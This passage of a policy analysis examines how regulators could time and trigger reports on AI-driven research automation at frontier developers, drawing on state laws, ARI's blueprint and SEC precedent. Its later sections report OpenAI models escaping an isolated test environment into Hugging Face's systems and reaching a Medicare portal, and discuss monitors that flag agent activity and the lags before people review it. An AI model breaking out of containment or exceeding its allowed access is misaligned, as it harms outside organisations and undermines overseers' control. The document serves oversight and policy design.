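Restarting the reporting interval after each update report also moves companies onto different dates, which makes the companies harder to compare. An agency could avoid this by keeping the same quarterly dates for every company and treating update reports as additional, roughly as ARI's blueprint does.

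Very frequent model updates cause a different problem. If a company updates its model every three weeks but needs four weeks to prepare each report, it will have replaced each model before filing that model's report. Charnock and colleagues concede that frequent changes could tempt companies to rush their reports.

Lawmakers already require early updates when less urgent information changes. Under New York's act, a covered developer files a statement of its owners, addresses and contacts, and renews it every two years or when the information materially changes, whichever comes first. The quarterly summaries have no such provision. A company must therefore file early when its ownership changes, but not when its research automation advances sharply, unless that advance leads to a safety incident.

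### When nothing has changed

Regular reports can become a routine that teaches officials nothing. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, a commentary that approves of SB 53 overall, objects that companies must file the quarterly summaries "even when nothing has changed" and that the resulting paperwork could bury the information that matters.

Claude's share of Anthropic's research has grown so fast that a quarter without changes now looks unlikely at the leading developers. Such a quarter is more likely at a company well behind the leaders, or while a developer waits for a long training run to finish.

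A short signed statement that nothing has changed is worth having, because a company that files nothing may have had no changes to report, overlooked some, or decided that they weren't material. If it files a full report in January and signed no-change statements in April and July, an official in August knows that the January description still held in July. Without those statements, the official has a seven-month-old description and can't tell whether it is still true.

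The signature matters because whoever signs has to ask the research teams first, which may uncover a change that nobody had thought to report. The company can also be punished if the signed statement is false, and it is usually easier to prove that than to prove that the company should have volunteered something. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. In New York, the penalty for a false statement of this kind is up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

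A series of no-change statements can hide a large change if each one covers only the time since the previous statement. Suppose a company counts a five-point rise in automation as a change, and automation rises by four points a month. The company could truthfully report no change every month for a year while automation rose by 48 points. Each statement should measure change from the last full report and give the current figures so that officials can check it.

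This makes the statement a small signed table, which is still far less work than a full report. Charnock and colleagues take up a suggestion by Delaney and colleagues that a report's length should depend on how much has changed. A quarterly report on a largely unchanged system could mostly reaffirm the earlier safety argument. Charnock and colleagues would still have companies report any new use of AI in sensitive work, even if the earlier argument already covers it.

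The Reason Foundation also says the filings will achieve little unless the state analyses and shares what it collects, which is harder to ensure through timing. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish information each year about safety incidents, but has no equivalent requirement for the internal-use summaries.

### Deriving an interval from a doubling time

An agency can calculate the interval it needs if it first decides how far behind it is willing to be. One reasonable limit is a single doubling, so that no measure is ever more than twice the value in the newest report officials have read. The maximum age, as before, is T + p + q weeks: interval, preparation and reading. If d is the doubling time, also in weeks, the limit is

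T + p + q ≤ d, so T ≤ d − p − q

The table gives the longest interval that satisfies this for several doubling times and three totals of preparation and reading time.

| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Interval if p + q = 8 weeks | If 4 weeks | If 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.5 weeks | Training efficiency today | 11.5 weeks | 15.5 weeks | 17.5 weeks |
| 13 weeks | Fastest estimate for the length of tasks AI can complete | 5 weeks | 9 weeks | 11 weeks |
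| 8.7 weeks | Growth model, about a year after full automation | 0.7 weeks | 4.7 weeks | 6.7 weeks |
| 4.8 weeks | Growth model, about 15 months after full automation | None | 0.8 weeks | 2.8 weeks |

At today's rate of progress in training efficiency, a 13-week interval is a week and a half too long. It is much too long for tracking the length of tasks AI can complete, which doubles faster. An agency that follows several measures should base its interval on the shortest doubling time among those it would act on.

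The interval depends heavily on the choice of one doubling as the limit. At today's doubling time for training efficiency, an agency that could tolerate a fourfold difference could wait up to 31 weeks between reports, so a report every six months would be enough. If it could tolerate only a 50% difference, it would need a report about every three weeks. One doubling makes sense if the agency sets its warning level at half the level at which it would intervene. A company that was just under the warning level in the last report would then still be below the intervention level when officials read the next one.

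That reasoning covers only when officials learn of a change. If they also need time to act before the measure doubles, the interval must shrink by the length of the decision delay. The earlier example assumed 30 days for a decision, which would cut the interval from 11.5 weeks to about seven at a doubling time of 19.5 weeks.

The table also shows that shortening the interval eventually gains little. With eight weeks of preparation and reading, moving from quarterly to monthly reports cuts the maximum age from 21 weeks to 12. Weekly reports would cut it to nine, and daily reports to just over eight, so the company would file 365 reports a year to gain less than a week over the weekly schedule. If a measure doubles in eight weeks or less, only faster preparation and reading can keep officials within one doubling of the current value.

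Some of that time is easy to save. A rule could require figures to be no more than a week old when the company files them. A standard format would let the agency's software compare each filing with the previous one on arrival. Illinois's act and the FRONTIER Act already require machine-readable summaries in the public reports that accompany new models, but not in the confidential summaries on internal use.

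The written analysis takes longest, so it makes sense to report the figures separately. A monthly page of figures that took a week to prepare and a week to read would never be much more than six weeks old. That is recent enough even if the doubling time is 8.7 weeks, in which case an ordinary quarterly report would be more than two doublings behind. The company could still send its full risk analysis every quarter, and officials could use the monthly figures to judge how urgently to read it.

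### Intervals that shorten automatically

A legislature that fixes an interval now has to guess how fast research will move several years from now. It could instead write the formula into the rule. After each report, the agency would calculate the doubling time from the two latest figures, subtract the time needed to prepare and read a report, and use the result to set the next interval, up to a maximum of 13 weeks.

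If a measure grew 1.6 times over a 13-week quarter, its doubling time would be about 19 weeks and the next report would be due in 11 weeks. If the measure doubled over the quarter, the next report would be due in five weeks. If it tripled, the formula would leave less than two days before the next report, and the agency would need another arrangement, such as continuous access.

The formula gives too long an interval when progress is accelerating, because it uses the pace of the period that has just ended. In the growth model, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the measured doubling time is 13 weeks, the next doubling would take about ten, and the right interval would be two weeks instead of five. A safety margin could allow for this, but it would lead to unnecessary reports if progress is steady.

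Uncertain measurements are a bigger difficulty. METR's estimates of how much faster Anthropic's models are now improving ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times. If the old doubling time was 19.5 weeks, the new one could be anywhere from just under seven weeks to about 18. If preparing and reading a report takes eight weeks, the longer doubling time would allow almost ten weeks between reports, while the shorter one would allow no workable interval.

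Companies could also manipulate the result, since they produce the figures and would file less often if progress looked slow. A company could schedule a major update for the day after a cut-off date, or have an employee briefly approve each AI decision and then stop counting the work as led by AI. A badly chosen benchmark could mislead the agency even if companies are honest. Charnock and colleagues recommend reporting scores on RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, two tests of research and programming skill, but note that the best models may be approaching the maximum on both. Scores near the maximum can barely rise, so measured progress would almost stop and the formula would lengthen the interval just as the models became most capable.

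Under the FRONTIER Act, each verifier would use its judgement instead of a formula to decide how often to report on its client, based on how the risks are evolving, but at least every six months. A company would find it harder to influence the schedule by manipulating a single number. However, the company hires the verifier, and a verifier that reports every month may attract fewer clients than one that reports twice a year.

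The bill contains rules against conflicts of interest, but its licensing terms would give verifiers a stronger incentive to report problems early and often. The government could revoke a verifier's licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had already reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the company had failed to carry it out.

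A formula would be safer if it used the fastest-moving of several measures, including some that are hard to fake. The computing power that AI agents consume is a good candidate, because the company needs accurate records of it to run its own data centres. The interval could also shorten automatically but lengthen only with the agency's consent, and drop to its minimum whenever a company failed to supply a figure. A company could then still avoid a shorter interval by understating its pace, but it could not get a longer one that way alone.

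## Deciding which events force an extra report

With a trigger, officials can learn of a change months before the next regular report, if the company and the agency agree on which changes count. American securities regulators faced the same question with listed companies, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) based part of its August 2026 blueprint on their answer.

### ARI's quarterly and event filings

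Listed companies in the United States file a financial report with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) every quarter on Form 10-Q. If something important happens in between, they announce it on Form 8-K within four business days. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) explains that some events, such as a bankruptcy, require an 8-K automatically. Others, such as a cyberattack, require one only if the company judges them material, meaning that a reasonable investor would very probably consider them important.

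ARI would adapt both forms to research automation, taking its quarterly filings and four-business-day deadline from them. The scheme would apply only to companies that have started training a model with at least 10^26 computing operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

An auditor could check most of the quarterly figures. The main one is the share of computing power that goes to autonomous AI work, which companies would report separately for each of four broad categories of research activity. Companies could add their own estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's time the AI replaced, but only as a supplement.

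Companies would also report how well people still supervise the work, using a test that the government sets in advance. The test covers whether people can and do step in before AI output enters the wider research process, whether that output arrives slowly enough to check properly, and whether supervisors have the information they need and real control over the AI's decisions. The auditable figure is the fraction of autonomous output that a person examines. Suppose AI agents produce 1,000 pieces of work a week and people check 400 of them. If output quadruples and people can still check only 400, the review rate falls from 40% to 10%, even if the AI's share of the work barely changes.

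An extra filing would give the auditable measures of "material R&D automation gains" and list any responses in the company's safety framework that the change had activated. A company might argue that it need not file after a collapse in human review because that is not a gain in automation. A rule could prevent this by requiring a filing whenever the review rate halves.

ARI proposes that Congress set the four categories and a regulator set the subcategories, measurement rules and filing deadlines. The blueprint gives no figure for how large a shift must be to count as material. In October 2026 ARI published a further proposal on disclosure. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, describes it as a way to give Washington a closer look at AI's role in building new models. According to PYMNTS's *AI Disclosure Proposal Targets How Models Help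 Build Their Successors* (2026), large developers would have to disclose whether and how extensively they use their own AI to build new models. Neither summary defines a material change, so anyone drafting a rule should check the October text for a definition.

### Four kinds of trigger

The easiest trigger to assign a date to is when a company starts using a new model internally. Delaney and colleagues would require a report whenever that model is substantially more capable or riskier. The company first compares the model with everything it has released to the public. The model needs attention if it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or comes from a new kind of training that makes bad intentions harder to rule out. Small changes, such as one new tool or a fixed bug, can wait for the quarterly report.

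The company then checks whether its previous safety argument still holds. That argument can rest on the model being unable to do serious harm, not being inclined to, or not having the opportunity. If any of these grounds has weakened, or if a serious and unforeseen incident has occurred, the company has 14 days to send an update. Delaney and colleagues expect arguments based on inability to be the most likely to weaken, since models keep improving.

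This trigger works less well if a company gives more research to a model it already has. Delaney and colleagues count a released model with expanded internal access as internal use, but expanded access is not one of the three grounds in the first comparison. A company could give a released model ten times as much of its research and arguably never have to consider whether its safety argument still holds.

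A second option is to require a report when a model crosses a capability threshold in the company's own safety framework. Under ARI's blueprint, each framework would have to include such thresholds for automated research and state when the company will notify the federal authorities. The advantage is that the company has already said the threshold matters. But it can be hard to tell whether a model has crossed one. METR, for example, judged only that Anthropic's models had plausibly done so. The company should therefore have to report once it can no longer rule out that a model has crossed the threshold.

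Safety incidents are a third kind of trigger. Kwon and Casper note that California and New York require companies to state in incident reports whether the incident involved internal use. Incidents are worth reporting quickly, but they are a poor signal of research speed, because a company's research could become five times faster without an incident and a serious incident could occur without any speedup.

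The fourth is a measured change, such as a ten-point rise in the share of research that AI leads. It is the only one of the four that directly tracks research automation, but it is also the slowest, because a new model has to affect how people work before the figures change, and then someone has to collect them.

### What a quarterly report could miss about Mythos Preview

If Anthropic had filed a quarterly report just before Mythos Preview entered internal use on 24 February 2026, officials would have learned of the model from the company's public announcement on 7 April. A report for January to March would have covered the start of internal use, but if Anthropic had taken three weeks to prepare it, it would have arrived on 21 April, two weeks after the announcement.

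Even that report might not have shown much. Anthropic used the model on only 36 of the quarter's 90 days, so any figure averaged over the whole quarter would mostly reflect days when the company wasn't using it.

The table shows when an extra report would have been due under different rules, assuming that Delaney and colleagues' 14 days start when internal use begins.

| Rule | Clock starts | Report due | Compared with the announcement |
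|---|---|---|---|
| ARI, if the model's arrival counts as a material change | 24 February | 2 March | 36 days before |
| Delaney and colleagues | 24 February | 10 March | 28 days before |
| ARI, if the company notices faster research after two weeks | 10 March | 16 March | 22 days before |
| Calendar-quarter report | 31 March | 21 April | 14 days after |

The most doubtful row has Anthropic noticing faster research after two weeks. By one account, Claude still led only about 1% of the company's research and development in March. If ARI's "material shift" means a change in that measured share, Anthropic could truthfully have said in mid-March that no material shift had happened yet.

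A trigger tied to the model's arrival avoids this problem and would have taken little extra work. Delaney and colleagues mention that Anthropic ran a 24-hour review before internal use began, so the company already had a recorded date and some test results. According to Kwon and Casper, California and New York also expect large developers to review their risk assessments when deciding whether to use a model "extensively internally". A legislature could require developers to send the agency a short notice when they make that decision. It would have to define "extensively" first, since Kwon and Casper find that both laws leave key boundaries undefined.

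### Three tests of a measured change

A rule based on a measured change can produce very different reports depending on how it compares the figures. Suppose the share of AI-led work at a company rises from 1% to 26% in six months, roughly as it did at Anthropic. Nobody outside the company knows the path between those points, so the table gives two possibilities, one in which the share rises by about 4.2 percentage points every month and one in which it grows by 72% a month.

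| Month | Steady rise | Accelerating rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 5.2% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 9.3% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 13.5% | 5.1% |
| 4 | 17.7% | 8.8% |
| 5 | 21.8% | 15.1% |
| 6 | 26.0% | 26.0% |

A *jump rule* requires an extra report when the share rises by at least ten points from one month to the next. A *doubling rule* requires one when the share has at least doubled since the last extra report, and a *cumulative rule* requires one when the share has risen by at least ten points since that report. For the first extra report, both of these rules use month 0 as the baseline. The calculation leaves out quarterly reports for now.

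| Rule | Reports during the steady rise | Reports during the accelerating rise |
|---|---|---|
| Jump rule | None | Month 6 |
| Doubling rule | Months 1 and 3 | Months 2, 4 and 6 |
| Cumulative rule | Months 3 and 6 | Months 5 and 6 |

The jump rule misses the steady rise. At 4.2 points a month, AI could go from leading 1% of the work to leading all of it in two years without triggering an extra report. Measuring more often makes this worse, because each step gets smaller. With weekly measurements, the largest step in the accelerating rise would be about three points, so the jump rule would miss that rise too.

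The doubling rule gives the earliest warning, but on the accelerating path a rise of only two points would trigger its first report. With a measurement error of five points, that rise could be noise. The rule also stops working once the share passes 50%, because the share cannot double again.

When AI already leads most of the work, it makes more sense to track the share still left to people and require a report whenever that share halves. A move from 90% AI-led work to 95% halves the work that people must still do, which could raise the limit on the overall speed-up from ten times to twenty. Neither the jump rule nor the cumulative rule would require a report for that move. The halving test is almost useless early on, since it would not require its first report until AI led about half the work, so a reporting rule would need both kinds of test.

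Of the three rules, only the cumulative one catches slow drift at levels below 90%, because its starting point stays fixed until the company reports. But in the steady case, its reports would come in months 3 and 6, when quarterly reports would be due anyway. Lowering the threshold to five points would bring reports in months 2, 4 and 6 of the steady rise, and in months 4, 5 and 6 of the accelerating one. A threshold should be smaller than the change officials expect in a normal quarter, or it will add nothing to the regular reports. It should also be larger than the measurement error. For this company, that leaves roughly 5 to 12 points.

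The figures also have to arrive promptly. Anthropic's index appeared about two months after the work it measured, so an extra report based on it would have been late before any filing period began. Records of computing power are faster to compile, which is a good reason to base measured triggers on them and use the slower index as a check.

### Definitions that take years to settle

ARI's plan to leave the details to a regulator has a discouraging precedent. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). The act would require companies that run essential services, such as power and water, to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. Congress left the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to decide which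 companies and incidents would count.

CISA proposed a definition in April 2024 but missed its legal deadline of October 2025 for a final version. It sent a final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the review was still pending on 10 November. Until the rule takes effect, only civilian federal agencies have to report incidents to CISA. Reporting is voluntary for companies, and the 72-hour deadline had not yet applied to any of them more than four years after Congress passed the law.

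Under the proposed definition, an incident would count if it caused a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, a serious effect on safety and resilience, a significant disruption of operations, or a significant compromise through a third party. Each criterion depends on a word such as "substantial" or "serious" that two careful lawyers could read differently. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) describes public meetings in June at which participants urged CISA to narrow the rule. Officials repeatedly replied by asking for specific wording and objective criteria.

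Another of CIRCIA's difficulties would not carry over to AI. In Coyer's *Shutdown Stalls Compliance Plans for Cyber Breach Reporting Rule*, the lawyer Edward McNicholas says that the unclear definition of critical infrastructure made it hard even to tell clients whether the law covered them. ARI's thresholds for computing power and spending would leave much less doubt about which companies have to file, so the main uncertainty would be when they have to file.

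A delay like CIRCIA's would be a serious problem for a rule about research automation. ARI's whole scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, so four years of rulemaking would take up nearly half of that time. Congress could prevent this by writing provisional numbers into the statute that apply until the regulator replaces them. A ten-point cumulative rule is crude, but a company could comply with it from the first day.

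### Staying under the threshold

Exact thresholds also have a weakness, because companies can arrange their work to stay below them. Under a rule triggered by sudden jumps, a company could introduce a powerful model to a tenth of its researchers each month, so that no single month showed a large rise. Under a rule that exempts minor changes, it could add twenty tools one at a time. This can happen without any intent to avoid reporting, since companies often introduce new systems gradually for good engineering reasons.

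A cumulative test deals with both cases, provided that it covers minor changes as well as large ones.

Shares are also easy to dilute. Suppose AI agents use 20 of the 100 units of computing power in one of ARI's categories. Over the next quarter, the company doubles the agents' use to 40 units. It also starts a large training run and puts it in the same category, bringing the total to 250. The autonomous share falls from 20% to 16%. A test based on the share alone would miss the doubling, but a rule that also counted the absolute amount would require a report.

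A test based on judgement is harder to get around than a numerical one, which is one argument for keeping a general duty to report material changes alongside the numerical tests. American courts weigh the probability of an event against its size when they decide whether it is material, as Strauss and colleagues explain. A similar test for research automation would cover changes whose effects nobody has measured yet. If a company thought a new model had a one-in-ten chance of doubling the pace of its research, that possibility might well be material on the day staff started using the model, even though the most likely outcome was a much smaller change.

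### Reporting everything to be safe

A company that is unsure whether a change is material has good reason to report it anyway. ARI would punish knowingly false statements and missing records, but never a truthful disclosure by itself. An unnecessary filing would take some staff time, while a missing one could lead to an investigation.

Critics of CIRCIA expect this kind of caution to flood CISA with low-impact reports. The law firm Wiley describes this concern about the proposed definition in *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), and Fein and colleagues heard the same complaint at the June meetings. An incident could count under that definition even if the affected systems had nothing to do with critical infrastructure.

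The volume would be much smaller for AI, since ARI's scheme covers a handful of companies while CIRCIA covers 16 sectors of the economy. But a developer that adjusts its internal models every day could still file every day, and an important filing would be easy to overlook.

Vague standards can also lead to too little reporting. Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* says that a committee advising the SEC found that companies tended either to overstate their AI activities or to underreport them, and gave unclear materiality standards as one reason. Because companies err in both directions, an agency can't correct for the errors by assuming every company exaggerates.

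One remedy is to list changes that never need an extra filing, as Delaney and colleagues do with bug fixes and single new tools, as long as those changes still count towards the cumulative total. Strauss and colleagues suggest another, which is to use unusual movements in a company's figures to prompt an internal review, without treating them as proof that something material has happened. For research automation, a five-point rise could oblige the company to decide within a few days whether the change was material and to write down its reasons. A ten-point rise would require a filing whatever the company decided. Officials would receive fewer reports and could later inspect the written decisions if a company seemed to have stayed silent too often.

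### Whether triggers could replace regular reports

President Trump proposed that listed companies report twice a year instead of quarterly. In response, Strauss and colleagues argue that the question of what is material enough to disclose matters more than how often companies report. They say fixed dates encourage companies to arrange their decisions around the calendar and can delay important news. They want companies to treat more things as material than they do now, and to disclose those promptly. They acknowledge in the paper that one of them, Tim O'Reilly, has invested in the Long Term Stock Exchange. The exchange's own proposal to end quarterly reporting may have prompted the president's.

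The case of Mythos Preview supports much of this argument. Under monthly rather than quarterly reporting, officials would still have had to wait for the month to end and for the company to prepare its figures, while a notice of the model's arrival could have reached them within days. If an agency could make only one improvement to a quarterly schedule, a clear trigger for new internal models would probably help more than two extra reports per quarter.

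The argument gives weaker support for relying on triggers alone. Strauss and colleagues' best evidence is the SEC's 2023 rule on cyberattacks, which requires companies to report material attacks within four business days. They judge that the rule "seems to have worked" because disclosures became faster and more comparable, and they give some of the credit to strong enforcement and to guidance that companies had been following since 2011. But a cyberattack is usually a distinct event that a company can discover on a particular day. Research automation mostly grows gradually, so the company has to decide when that growth counts as an event.

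Their own data also give reason for caution about that decision. They collected 7,856 event filings about AI from 1,741 companies between November 2022 and September 2025. An AI model classed about two-thirds of the filings as positive in tone. The filings rarely mentioned safety. Most came under a voluntary catch-all heading, which Strauss and colleagues take as a sign that companies weren't sure where AI news belonged or when it was important enough to report.

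Strauss and colleagues' test for what counts as material is a deeper mismatch. They would have companies file when an AI failure or change has a meaningful effect on operations, customers, compliance or financial results, and they reject "an AI model changed" as a trigger. That suits investors, who care about the effect on the business. But an agency that wants time to respond to faster research can't wait for the effect, because much of that time will be gone by then.

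Strauss and colleagues call event filings insufficient by themselves and also want a yearly report on how each company manages AI, though a year is far too long between reports on research automation. Delaney and colleagues likewise keep quarterly reports to catch small changes that add up. Regular reports also supply the starting figure that any cumulative test needs, and officials still receive them from a company whose staff never noticed that a trigger had applied.

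Regular reports can also reveal a missed trigger. If a company under a ten-point cumulative rule reports 13.5% in one quarter and 26% in the next, with no extra report in between, officials can see that it should have filed one and can ask when it crossed the threshold. ARI would let the regulator examine the company's internal records in such a case and tighten its reporting duties if the findings justified it.

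## Setting the deadline after an event is discovered

ARI's four-business-day filing deadline would apply to material changes in research automation. The state laws passed so far set filing deadlines of 24 hours to 15 days, but only for safety incidents. A deadline for research automation would share their main weakness, which is that the countdown starts only when the company notices the event.

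### Deadlines in the laws and bills

| Rule | Deadline | The clock starts when the company | Does internal use count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days | Discovers the incident | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | Determines that an incident occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | Learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred | Yes |
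| All three states, imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Discovers the risk | Yes |
| EU Code, serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Becomes aware that its model was involved | Probably, before a release |
| EU Code, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same | Same |
| EU Code, death | 10 days | Same | Same |
| EU Code, serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | Same | Same |
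| AI Incident Reporting Act (House bill) | 7 days | Discovers dangerous activity | Depends on which models the Commerce Department covers |

The entries for California and New York follow the texts that AGORA and the New York State Senate reproduce. For Illinois, the starting point comes from Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), and the 24-hour deadline comes from Davis Wright Tremaine. The European deadlines come from Measure 9.3 of the Code of Practice, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. They allow for delay in "exceptional circumstances".

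Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the federal bill in June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The bill would also give the Commerce Department 48 hours to tell congressional leaders about the most serious incidents. California and New York allow officials to pass reports on but set no deadline for doing so.

California and New York define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so an incident can count even if nobody outside the company has access to the model. The incident report must state whether the incident was associated with internal use. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that Illinois modelled its act closely on the other two, and Morrison Foerster lists matching contents for incident reports in Illinois.

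The European position is less clear. The Code's definition of using a model includes use by the company itself. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) quotes European Commission guidelines under which a model's lifecycle begins with its main training run. An incident before release therefore probably counts if the company later puts the model on the market. A model that never leaves the company may fall outside the Code.

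The deadline matters only if an incident meets the definition, and the American definitions are narrow. In California and New York, a *critical safety incident* is one of the following:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
- The company loses control of a model and a person dies or suffers injury.
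- A catastrophic risk becomes real. The laws define such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Only the deception test can apply before anyone suffers harm, and no part of the definition would cover a sudden rise in the share of research that AI leads.

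The 24-hour notice may also bypass the office that handles AI reports, because it goes to whichever authority is appropriate for the emergency, such as the police. Wilson Sonsini describes the notice in Illinois as separate from the 72-hour report. In California, the Office of Emergency Services could learn of a life-threatening incident two weeks after the police did.

### When the clock starts

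California's statute doesn't define discovery, so a company could argue that it had discovered nothing until its investigators had finished and its lawyers had agreed on what happened. New York leaves less room for this, because a company that knows enough to form a reasonable belief has 72 hours to report, even if its investigation is still open. However, New York's act also contains a 72-hour deadline that runs from a formal determination, and it doesn't specify which deadline applies if the two periods start on different days. Adding "whichever is earlier" to the act would resolve the ambiguity.

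A reasonable-belief test is also easier to check afterwards. An investigator can compare the date of the report with the messages and monitoring records the company already held, without having to establish when an executive became convinced.

None of these clocks covers the time before the company notices an event. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) divides the time between an AI agent's harmful action and its correction into three lags. The flagging lag lasts from the action until an automated monitor marks it as suspicious. The review lag lasts from that flag until a person looks at it, and the fixing lag lasts from the review until someone stops the activity or repairs the damage.

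A case that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 illustrates the lags between detection, review and response. The company's monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the company stopped the run 2.5 hours after that. The whole sequence took less than three hours, about nine-tenths of it after human review began. Even a 24-hour deadline would have allowed the company to report the incident long after it was over. An agency can't expect to intervene in an incident this fast, although an early report could help it prevent a repeat.

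The review lag can grow much longer if flags arrive faster than people can read them. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags at a company whose staff review about 50 records of agent activity a week, the figure Anthropic has reported. Reviewing them all would take 100 weeks at that pace, and finishing within 15 days would require working about 47 times as fast. If discovery means that a person has understood the problem, California's clock might not start until someone read the relevant flag.

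The example probably overstates the danger. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts in an ordinary week, and software then filters and summarises them, leaving about 50 for people to review. Another 5,000 raw flags would add only 5%. A two-year queue would build up only if all 5,000 passed the filters and needed human review. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that a company could probably speed up in an emergency. Anthropic also reports that its human reviews almost always happen within a week of the activity.

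But the filters may stop an important flag from reaching a person, and it is unclear whether a company has "learned" facts that only its software has processed. A rule could settle this by counting the deadline from any flag above a set severity, unless a person examined and dismissed it within 48 hours.

For less serious flags, a company could include its average lags in its regular reports. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that a surge of flags that lengthens the lags could alert a government that human reviewers are overwhelmed. They would have companies separately count the flags that AI agents resolve without a person. Otherwise a company could make its lags look better by removing people from the process.

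### The Medicare and Hugging Face incidents

Two incidents in 2026 show how much a deadline's starting point matters. In June, an OpenAI research model got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It accessed public and non-public files, as Coker reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026).

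In July, OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report describes the test as an internal cybersecurity evaluation and attributes much of the activity to a research model that only OpenAI staff could use.

| Step | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| The model breaks in | 18 June | July, after an internal outage on 4 July |
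| OpenAI discovers its model's involvement | Mid-August | By 21 July |
| OpenAI contacts the organisation affected | 10 September | By 21 July |
| The public first learns of the breach | By 24 September, from the Australian government | The week before 21 July, from Hugging Face |
| OpenAI publicly names its models as the cause | After notifying Australia | 21 July |

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) compiles a timeline of the Medicare breach from statements by Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, OpenAI's account and press reports. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing earlier training and test activity after the Hugging Face incident. It then took almost four weeks to email a public inbox at Services Australia, the government agency concerned. Staff checked the inbox once a day and read the email on 11 September. The agency told the Australian Signals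 Directorate, which handles national cybersecurity, on 15 September. Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken far too long, as Kobie reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026).

Of the 84 days between the breach and the email, 58 passed before OpenAI noticed the breach and 26 passed afterwards, if mid-August means 15 August. The table shows when a report would have been due if each rule had applied to the breach.

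| Rule | Report due | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| New York and Illinois, 72 hours | 18 August | 61 |
| EU Code, 5 days for a cybersecurity breach | 20 August | 63 |
| House bill, 7 days | 22 August | 65 |
| California, 15 days | 30 August | 73 |
| OpenAI's actual email | 10 September | 84 |

Any of these deadlines would have brought the notice forward, but the fastest would have done so by only 12 days more than the slowest. If OpenAI had found the breach within 30 days, the notice could have come about 28 days earlier, so a deadline for searching would have helped more in this case than a shorter deadline for reporting. A rule could require companies to search the records of internal tests for unauthorised outside access within a month.

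Probably none of these rules required OpenAI to tell Australia. Of the three state laws, only California's was in force, since 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). New York's doesn't take effect until January 2027. The core duties in Illinois begin on 1 January 2028, a year after the act takes effect, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The House bill is only a proposal.

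Neither incident is known to have killed or injured anyone or caused damage near $1 billion, so in California the duty to report would have depended on the deception test. The Hugging Face incident comes closer to meeting it, because the models got around controls meant to isolate them. But getting around a control doesn't always involve deception, and the deception must have materially increased catastrophic risk. The statute also exempts behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking ability, though arguably not to elicit an attack on its own infrastructure.

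Even for a reportable incident, the report would have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services. The statute lets state officials share reports with the federal government and appropriate state agencies but doesn't mention foreign governments. A rule meant to protect the victims of an incident therefore needs a separate deadline for telling them.

The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Both break-ins happened before enforcement began, although OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach afterwards. The Code is also voluntary, and it is doubtful whether it covers an unreleased research model that breaks into a system outside Europe.

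In the Hugging Face case, it is harder to decide which event the reporting deadline should have been counted from. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) reconstructed the events from a talk OpenAI gave in August. Agents first gained indirect internet access on 26 May. On 4 July their activity caused an outage, and OpenAI then repaired the weakness they had used. The agents later found another weakness and reached Hugging Face.

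PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026) reported that OpenAI named its models as the cause of the break-in in a statement on 21 July. The statement came at most 17 days after the break-in, but 56 days after the agents first reached the internet.

OpenAI learned that its models were responsible for the attack when it asked for some credentials to be cancelled and found that they already had been, because the attack had used them. If the countdown to a reporting deadline begins only when a company knows its model was involved, it might not have started until then. A reasonable-belief test could have started the countdown earlier, since OpenAI had missed several warning signs in the preceding weeks, as Sabin reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026).

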